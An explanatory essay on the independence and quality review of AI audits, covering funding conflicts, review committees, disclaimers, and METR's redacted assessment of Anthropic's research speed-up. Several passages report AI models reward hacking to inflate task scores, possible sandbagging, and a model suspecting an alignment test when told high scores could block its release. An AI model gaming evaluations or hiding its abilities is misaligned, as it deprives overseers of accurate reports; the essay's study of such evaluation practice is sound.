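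The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned the company. The fifth acknowledged the company in a footnote. The Decoder reported the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems without knowing of OpenAI's involvement.

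Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name the sponsor. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch admitted that the contract had not prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. When OpenAI announced its score, Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

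This doesn't show that o3's score was too high, and FrontierMath is a benchmark, not an audit. But for weeks, readers could have mistaken the score for a result on an independent test, because they didn't know that the company owned the test and had most of the answers. If they had known, they could have waited for a result on problems whose solutions the company didn't have.

Epoch AI has since become more open about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as grants that include $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page gives amounts for nearly all the large donations but none for the client work, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch depends on any one company. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry whose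 progress it measures.

### Who could capture the alternatives?

Several proposals would stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Each gives someone else influence over the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund's managers | AI companies that join | Large contributors, who can threaten to leave |
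| Compulsory levy | An administrator created by law | AI companies | Politicians who control the administrator, or established auditors who influence its rules |
| Appointment by a regulator | The regulator | Usually the company under audit | Politicians or companies with influence over the regulator |
| Demand from insurers | The insurer, or the company with the insurer's approval | The insurer, or the company | Insurers that want to win business more than they want to measure risk |

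*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an industry fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the auditors. Companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which came to about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at the time. Companies could set up the fund without a law, but they could also stop paying into it. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

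Companies could also influence a fund's auditors by writing the standards the auditors apply. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies plan to create their own safety standards body without government oversight. Auditors independent of any one company would still be of limited use if they had to apply weak standards that the companies had written together.

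Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, modelled on the fees that American law makes public companies pay to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. A committee would assign each AI auditor, and a company could object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise but could not pick a replacement. Auditors would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The levy would also fund repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment and the hardest for a company to escape, but it needs legislation and several institutions that do not exist yet. The researchers also work for organisations in the evaluation business, which could gain from such a fund.

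A simpler option is for a regulator to appoint the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm, and the firm pays whether it or the authority appoints the reviewer. A reviewer appointed by the authority has little reason to please the firm but does have reason to please the authority, which matters if ministers want a particular answer.

Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk they cover. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to an 1865 boiler explosion at a brewery, after which local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. AI is harder to insure, since one fault could harm people in many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurance will need clear liability laws, and an insurer has little reason to investigate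 harm that nobody would have to pay for. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for an AI insurance company, think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one payment model because there is so little evidence.

### When reputation is enough

A paid auditor has some reason to be accurate because its business depends on its reputation. Readers who catch it flattering one client may stop trusting its reports on all the others. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms, but warn that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight by regulators. Arthur Andersen, a famous accounting firm with a great deal to lose, still overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, an energy company that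 paid it millions in consulting fees.

Reputation works only if someone can discover the auditor's mistakes. In Gujarat, the colleges did this by repeating the measurements. Outsiders can repeat an auditor's tests of a public chatbot, but they will struggle to check a finding that rests on a company's internal records.

The people who choose the auditor must also want an honest one. In Gujarat's old system, auditors could get more work by being known for leniency than for accuracy, because the plants they audited hired them. An employer that fears a discrimination lawsuit might refuse to buy a hiring tool without a strict audit, which would give the vendor a reason to pay for one, but job applicants have no such bargaining power.

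Finally, reputation keeps an auditor honest only if its good name is worth more to it than the client's business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is a reason not to rely on reputation alone in frontier AI, where auditors have so few possible clients.

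## How does an audit body check its findings before publication?

Outsiders can rarely spot a mistake in a finding that rests on a company's private records, so the audit body has to catch it before publication. It usually does this through quality review, in which people who did not work on the audit check its evidence and conclusions. AI auditors can borrow review methods from several older professions.

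### Methods from other professions

Financial auditors have the strictest rules. Before an accounting firm releases an audit report, a senior person from outside the audit team reviews the team's most important judgements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets out rules for this review in *International Standard on Quality Management 2, Engagement Quality Reviews* (ISQM 2), which can also apply to assurance work on subjects other than accounts. Auditors of American public companies follow *AS 1220*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

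Under AS 1220, the reviewer must know enough to have led the audit. ISQM 2 requires anyone who led the audit to wait two years before reviewing it, and AS 1220 rules out anyone who led either of the two previous audits. The same difficult judgements tend to come up every year, so a former leader would be reviewing their own earlier decisions.

The reviewer questions the audit team, reads the documents behind its main judgements and decides whether they support the conclusion. The reviewer doesn't have to gather new evidence or check every part of the audit. For assurance work outside accounting, ISQM 2 gives the choice of criteria as an example of a judgement to review. Reviewing that choice matters in AI audits because auditors often have to write the criteria themselves.

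Under AS 1220, the client can't use the report until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer must refuse approval if they know that the team had too little evidence, reached the wrong overall conclusion, wrote an unsuitable report or worked for a firm that was not independent of the client. The firm's files must record the reasons for a refusal. Under ISQM 2, the lead auditor can't date the report until the review is complete.

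Certification bodies don't leave the certification decision to the audit team. Their main standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1 (*Conformity assessment*, 2015), treats the audit and the decision as separate steps. Under the *Principles of impartiality and objectivity* of Normec, a certification company, people who took no part in the audit decide whether to award the certificate, so an auditor who has grown friendly with a client can't award it alone.

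Certifiers must also manage threats to their impartiality. An earlier text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2014), had a clause on a "committee for safeguarding impartiality". The 2015 edition has no separate clause for one, but certifiers may still use such a committee. European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, advised that committee members need to meet competence criteria only if they also do certification work. On a related standard for product certification, European Accreditation (2022) said that this kind of group must balance different interests and let no party dominate. Such a committee might notice that a certifier depends too heavily on one client, but it shouldn't be expected to find an error in the statistics.

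A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology* (2025), covers the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, says that it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and is meant to ensure that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. ISO argues that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems in areas such as ethics and data quality. The standard has sections on technical competence, conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take. But these bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, so they won't produce an error rate for a chatbot.

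Academic journals and news organisations have less formal methods, which suit bodies that publish their own research.

| Method | Who reviews | What they see | Can they stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement quality review | A senior auditor from outside the team | The team's main judgements and the documents behind them | Yes |
| Certification decision | People who took no part in the audit | The audit report and supporting records | Yes, by refusing the certificate |
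| Scientific peer review | Outside experts chosen by an editor | Usually the manuscript, and seldom all the raw data | The editor can reject the paper, but its authors can publish elsewhere |
| Legal and editorial read | Lawyers and editors | The draft and the evidence for its riskiest claims | Lawyers usually advise, and a senior editor decides |

Peer reviewers bring expertise that a small audit body may lack, but they often take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Lawyers work faster, but their job is to protect the publisher, so they may cut true statements that could lead to a lawsuit and leave in false ones that would not.

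### What a quality review committee does

An AI audit body can combine these methods in a quality review committee, a small group that must approve each report before release. For a test of a consumer chatbot, the committee would need someone who understands model testing and statistics, an expert in the chatbot's subject and at least one person from outside the body. A small body may not have enough people who did not work on the project. ISQM 2 lets small accounting firms with the same problem hire an outside reviewer.

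The committee's members also need enough authority to say no. ISQM 2 warns that a reviewer's authority is weakened when the lead auditor sets the reviewer's pay, or when people in the firm respect only those above them. In a small evaluator, the person leading the biggest project may also run the organisation. In that case, it would be safer if the board appointed the committee and the director could not remove its members.

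Members should recuse themselves if they worked on the test, are close to someone who did, or have a financial tie to the company or one of its rivals. They should stay out of the discussion as well as the vote, and the minutes should record their absence.

The four grounds for refusal in AS 1220 make a good checklist for the rest of the committee. Members can start reviewing before the test is finished, because a bad plan is easier to fix than a bad result. But a member who helps design the test will be reviewing their own work. So the committee can tell the team that its questions are too easy, for example, but the team should write the harder ones.

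ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) notes that one person can dominate a committee, or its members can echo each other. The manual is discussing committees inside the companies under audit, but auditors' own committees are no less prone to these problems. One remedy is for each member to write down an opinion before the meeting.

Those written opinions also record dissent. If members disagree about whether the evidence is sound, the body should delay the report while the team does more work. If they accept the evidence but disagree about what it means, the body can publish both readings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a similar criterion, that a report should describe any notable disagreement over how to interpret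 the results.

Members of an advisory board typically meet a few times a year to discuss strategy, don't read the audit transcripts and can't stop a report. A list of distinguished advisers on an audit body's website is therefore very weak evidence that a particular finding is right.

### Following one finding through review

Suppose an audit body asks a chatbot 50 questions about medicine doses, ten times each, and has a language model grade the answers. The grader marks 60 of the 500 answers unsafe, and the body wants to publish the finding that "the chatbot gave unsafe dosage advice in 12% of trials".

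The committee first asks what claim the test was meant to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report state this, and it describes three common kinds of claim: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. The dosage finding doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because it is about how often a product behaves badly in ordinary use. Researchers call this a propensity, and the playbook leaves open how to test for one. Auditors of consumer products therefore have to adapt advice meant for other tests.

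Next, the committee reads transcripts. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators keep full records of the tested model's answers and the grading model's decisions, along with the model version and settings. The committee draws its own random sample from these records because the examples the team picks may be the most shocking ones.

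The sample shows that the testing software had cut off the patient's weight in one question, so the chatbot could not have worked out the dose. The grader had marked eight of the ten answers to that question unsafe. The team repairs the question and asks it ten more times, and only one answer is unsafe. The total number of unsafe answers falls from 60 to 53, or 10.6% of all answers.

OpenAI calls this a broken problem and lists four other hazards that a reviewer should look for:

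- The model may find a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task (reward hacking).
- It may refuse to answer, which hides what it can do.
- It may have seen the questions or answers before (contamination).
- It may do badly on purpose because it recognises a test (sandbagging).

Reading transcripts can change a result a great deal. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

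The committee then checks the grading. Two pharmacists grade 100 of the chatbot's answers without seeing the model's grades, and they disagree with it on four. The model marks about 11 in every 100 answers unsafe, so four mistakes could change the unsafe rate by a third. The pharmacists therefore grade all 500. They clear 14 of the 53 answers that the model had marked unsafe and find seven unsafe answers that it had missed, which brings the total to 46, or 9.2%. The International Network advises checking automated graders against people, and McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include whether anyone did so and how often human graders agreed with each other.

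A colleague from outside the team repeats the whole test two weeks later from a new account, and the pharmacists judge 43 answers (8.6%) unsafe. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so a small difference like this is no cause for concern.

Of the 46 unsafe answers in the main test, 40 came from six questions about liquid medicines for children. The chatbot gave unsafe answers to those six questions 67% of the time and to the other 44 only 1.4% of the time. This difference is much more important for a parent to know than the overall rate.

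The committee therefore rejects the original sentence and approves this one: "In a test of 50 dosage questions, pharmacists judged 9% of the chatbot's answers unsafe, and most of these concerned liquid medicines for children." The committee doesn't allow "9% of the chatbot's dosage advice is unsafe", because the team chose the questions and real users may ask different ones.

Finally, the company gets a chance to check the facts. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. For its private tests, SecureBio also withholds the solutions and scoring details and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train for particular tasks. The dosage team also has to decide how much to show the company. If it sends all 50 questions, the company could fix those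 answers and leave similar ones wrong, but if it sends none, the company can't point out a mistaken grade. Sending the grading rules and a few full transcripts is a reasonable compromise.

If the company replies that it has now fixed the children's doses, the team should add this to the report and keep the finding. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should report safety failures even when the company fixes them before release, because otherwise the audit becomes just another stage of product development. The committee should also approve the final text after the company has commented, since that is when the team will be under most pressure to soften it.

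### What current guidance leaves out

Existing guidance for AI evaluators covers how to run and report tests in much more detail than who should review them. SecureBio's published practices have several strengths. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares, which can reveal whether a model has seen the shared ones. It also publishes its own reports, discloses whether it received funding and issues corrections. But it doesn't list an internal reviewer or committee among its practices, so readers can't tell whether anyone outside the project team checks its conclusions.

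STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each. They cover details such as the number of test runs, the uncertainty in the results and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. This first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed test can still get full marks if it describes the test clearly. An expert therefore still has to judge the test, but a good score means the report contains enough information to do so.

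The International Network comes closest to requiring review. It describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down their plan before collecting data, as best practice. Its version includes reviewing and approving a draft of the report before the evaluators start work with the model. This makes it harder to reinterpret a result after seeing it, but the document doesn't specify who should approve the draft. It also doesn't cover propensity tests or the interpretation of results.

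A reviewer is often most useful in checking how results are interpreted. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might stop its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not hiding its abilities. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control version. A checklist can ensure that the report includes both facts, but a reviewer has to judge how reassuring the headline should be.

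OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool, and says that a weak set-up can understate what a model can do. Following this advice would help sales by making its models look more capable, but it would also make them look more dangerous. The advice is sound, since a weak test could miss a real danger, but evaluators should still choose their own set-up and explain their choice.

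### Who checks the auditors?

A quality review committee works inside the audit body, so readers have to trust the body to run it properly. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" among AI auditors, and that he would build accreditation first. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, adds that people will always doubt the impartiality of auditors whose clients pay them, which is why accreditors need to oversee them.

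Certifiers that work to ISO standards can already be accredited. European Accreditation explains that certifiers and the national bodies that accredit them must both have one group of people make the assessment and another make the decision. ForHumanity wants both the national accreditation body and itself to oversee AI auditors. It licenses its audit schemes to those auditors, and it also charges fees for certifying individual auditors, so it has a reason to keep them as customers.

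Accreditation shows that an organisation is capable of good work, while inspectors read the files of finished audits to check whether the work was good. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes part of each report, but its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB also adopted a standard that requires firms to do more to find and respond to faults in completed audits (PCAOB, 2024). Firms will report on their quality controls on a non-public form, so the regulator will know more about an auditor's record than investors do.

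An inspector of AI auditors could regrade a sample of the dosage answers and read the committee's notes. This would be similar to the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat. The inspector would need a legal right to see confidential material. The auditor would need to have kept complete records, because the company may have withdrawn the model by the time of the inspection. The inspector would also need to know who the auditors are, and a public list such as California's auditor registry could help.

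Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board to write the standards inspectors use and keep them up to date. They argue that fixed rules go out of date too quickly, and point out that ChatGPT gained new underlying models and new ways of using it in less than a year. The board would mostly set principles, adding detailed rules where necessary. Its standards would cover how companies develop AI and manage safety, as well as the finished models.

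Up-to-date standards are clearly needed, but the proposal leaves the hardest choices open. Companies, auditors, regulators and others would have to agree on how to fund and structure the board, and on whether it should accredit auditors or only publish standards. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its overseers. If the board only published standards, it would have no way of knowing whether auditors followed them.

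### Could the committee be just for show?

Until such oversight exists, a committee appointed by the audit body may do nothing but approve its reports. The members may be friends of the director or want to be invited back. Even a full set of records can be misleading. In 2024, American regulators found that the accounting firm BF Borgers had failed to follow audit standards in hundreds of audits and quarterly reviews. Its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and falsely recorded that a quality reviewer had approved the work.

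Some evidence suggests that genuine review helps. In *Engagement Quality Review*, staff at the audit regulator PCAOB reported that reviewers had become involved earlier in audits, and found some signs that audits had improved after the standard AS 1220 took effect. The staff cautioned that this doesn't show the standard caused the improvement. The findings are also weak evidence about a voluntary committee at an AI evaluator that no regulator inspects.

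To answer the sceptic, an audit body could publish how many reports its committee approved, changed and held back, with examples such as the fall from 12% to 9%. The number of refusals means little alone, since a committee that never refuses a report may be weak or working with a careful team. Changes to numbers and conclusions are better evidence that the review works than changes to wording. The body could also compare the errors its committee caught with those that readers found after publication.

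The most convincing evidence that the committee catches errors would come from testing it. Someone outside the body could plant known errors in a practice report, such as a broken question or a biased grader, and count how many the committee finds. An outside expert could also pick a few published reports at random and review them again from the raw transcripts. Such a review would be much harder to fake than meeting minutes.

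## What do disclaimers and redactions do to a published finding?

Even after careful review, a finding is seldom published without disclaimers or redactions. The auditor adds disclaimers that limit what the finding means, and the company may remove some of the evidence behind it. There are good reasons for both, but either can also make weak work or bad news harder to see.

### Five kinds of disclaimer

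People use the word "disclaimer" for at least five kinds of statement. The samples below involve an imaginary audit body that tested a chatbot's advice on medicine doses and looked into how the company handles complaints.

| Statement | Sample sentence | What it tells the reader | What it cannot excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limitation | "We tested the free English website and did not test the paid app." | Where the finding stops | A headline about the chatbot in general |
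| Refusal to give an opinion | "The company withheld its complaint records, so we give no conclusion on how it handles complaints." | The auditor does not know | Hints elsewhere in the report that all is well |
| Limit on reliance | "We wrote this report for the company's board, and nobody else should rely on it." | The auditor had one reader's needs in mind | Quoting the report in advertisements |
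| Denial of endorsement | "A good result does not mean that we recommend this product." | The result is a measurement and carries no advice to buy | A wrong result, or a hidden payment |
| Denial of liability | "We accept no liability for losses from the use of this report." | Who the auditor thinks should bear the cost of a mistake | Careless work |

Readers can infer almost nothing about the strength of the evidence behind a finding from a denial of liability, because careful and careless auditors both use them. Whether the denial protects the auditor in court is a separate question.

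Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give a conclusion, for a pass. Under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard described earlier, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about one part of the subject may give a qualified conclusion, which accepts everything "except for" that part. If the gap could affect the whole conclusion, the auditor must give a disclaimer or, where the law allows, withdraw. An auditor gives an adverse conclusion when there is enough evidence to find that the company fell short. A company with something to hide might well prefer a disclaimer to an adverse conclusion, so the auditor should explain whether evidence is missing because the company lost its records or because it refused to hand them over.

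Scope limitations are most useful when they stop readers from mistaking an auditor's silence for approval. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and a staff survey, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Without that disclaimer, readers might have assumed that METR had reviewed the omissions and had no objection to them.

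Some research papers also carry disclaimers of endorsement. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, lists more than 40 authors but states that being listed doesn't mean a person endorses every claim. The disclaimer is honest, but it means the length of the author list doesn't show how many people support a particular proposal.

A caveat should be specific enough to change how someone uses the result, unlike a general warning that "results may vary". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by AAIMES Network, the international group of government evaluators, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A rival that scored 87 may therefore be no better.

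Findings can also go out of date because companies keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The dosage finding, for instance, could lapse when the company replaces the model. If the report gives only a general warning that AI changes quickly, readers have to guess whether the product has already changed.

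### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants have a more formal way to express confidence. They offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company's error rate is free of material misstatement." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the error rate is materially misstated."

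How much the negative form is worth depends on how hard the auditor looked. The IAASB, which wrote the standard, therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower. Neither level amounts to certainty, and neither measures how safe the product is. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a chatbot's error rate is 40%. (Audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act have their own set of opinions.)

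Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers. The levels also reflect how much an auditor must rely on the company's word, which is less clear from the accounting terms.

AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves. Auditors can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system, and they rely heavily on information from the company, so a company determined to mislead them might succeed. At AAL-2, auditors need more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less for granted and examine all relevant systems, procedures and risks, but only at AAL-4 could they rule out deception serious enough to matter.

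Brundage and colleagues say auditors should get more access at higher assurance levels (AALs), including to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff for interviews. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible, so no audit of a frontier developer can currently rule out that the company deceived the auditor. A report that implies otherwise overstates what the audit established.

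### Who controls publication?

An auditor usually signs a confidentiality agreement in return for inside access. Brundage and colleagues say that companies typically grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A confidentiality clause can cover the existence of a relationship as well as technical secrets. For example, OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI kept Epoch from naming OpenAI as the sponsor of FrontierMath.

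Most agreements should also let the company check a draft for factual errors and secrets, but it is difficult to let the company correct mistakes without letting it bargain over conclusions. METR (2026) found a good way to handle this when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's original review criticised the report's use of a staff survey and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

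In that original, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. But it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. If METR had published only that it agreed, readers would not have known that it found the report's evidence inadequate.

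A veto gives a company much more power than redaction does, because the company can stop the whole report. Readers may never learn that the audit took place, and the audits they do see are then a biased sample. Suppose companies commission ten audits and four of them find serious faults. If the companies veto three of those four, the public sees seven reports, only one of which is bad. If each audit were entered in a public register before the work started, people could at least notice that three reports were missing.

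Anthropic has promised that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but it keeps the right to remove any non-public information from what METR publishes. This right is broad because nearly all the evidence in an audit based on internal records is non-public. A company can therefore remove most of the evidence for the conclusions even if it cannot change the conclusions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

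METR's most important report on Anthropic so far tested this arrangement. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models presumably helped to assess the company.

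*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. Its staff saw training metrics and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. This depth of access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although the assessment covered a single question and METR still depended on Anthropic for its data.

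Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought the earlier figures for Anthropic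 might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The cause of the speed-up is less clear. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI had let people try far more ideas, because each had previously taken a day or two to set up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was sensible to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

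Readers can't settle the disagreement themselves because so much of the evidence is missing. In a notice at the top of the report, METR said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that could help its competitors move faster. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR did so in some detail, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

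METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence means, as well as its accuracy in reading it. According to Brinsa, METR admitted that it was relying on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can reasonably accept the report's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster, though how much faster is very uncertain. The 80% figure deserves much less trust because it is a subjective estimate based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

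### A gap that no redaction marks

In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day, METR said it thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

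METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than the public wording, which said it was less than two. The public wording was defensible, but it left out most of the company's doubt.

Readers can see where text has been blacked out. A summary can omit just as much, but only someone who has read both versions will notice. METR has been able to compare versions of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions for the public version. Ordinary customers could test Claude extensively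 without learning whether Anthropic's private estimates match its public ones.

### The case for withholding evidence

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. The AAIMES Network's paper argues for as much openness as possible by default, but makes exceptions for test questions about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and for methods of getting around a model's safeguards. A full account of a successful attack on a chatbot would also show others how to repeat it. The paper recommends that evaluators keep the real questions private and describe how they built and checked the test, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

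Evaluators also need to keep some harmless questions secret so that developers don't train later models on the answers. The network proposes that evaluators withhold part of every test, and warns that this won't reduce the risk much unless they withhold a large share.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access instead. Redacting trade secrets makes such access possible, since a company that expected its training methods to be published would let no evaluators in, and the public would learn less than it does from a redacted report.

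Anthropic also has a safety argument for keeping these secrets. If it has found ways to improve models twice as fast, publishing them could help every other developer speed up too, including less careful ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

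The AAIMES Network's paper offers little support for Anthropic on this point. Its reasons for withholding information mostly concern test design, and its examples do not include commercial secrets. The paper is about evaluations in general and may not have been written with internal company data in mind, but Anthropic's removal of evidence still needs a separate justification.

### Does redaction undo independence?

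The main argument against redaction by the auditee is that it can mislead readers even if every remaining word is true. If an auditor has six alarming pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the alarming ones as trade secrets, readers see mostly reassuring evidence. The auditor might still state that the risk is high, but that conclusion will look poorly supported, and the company can point this out.

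Six weeks before the Anthropic assessment, Ajeya Cotra published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, where she works. She thinks the science of how AI might escape human control is too immature for auditors to simply "verify" a company's claims, and that they should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult judgements, which is harder when evidence is withheld.

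Cotra gives several reasons. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing them privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from rapid progress, so they might weigh speed against safety differently. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

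She accepts that evaluators will need to redact some things, and that even METR did not publish everything from its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. But she thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could, which is not true of the Anthropic assessment.

Cotra and Anthropic disagree partly about what other companies would learn. She wants them to copy good safety practices, while Anthropic fears that they would copy its methods for going faster. What they would learn probably depends on the evidence. The date a new model became available to most employees shows a lot about the pace of progress but very little about how to build the model. A description of a new training technique would help other companies build models, while revealing very little about the pace of progress. A blanket right to redact "any non-public information"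 applies equally to both kinds of evidence.

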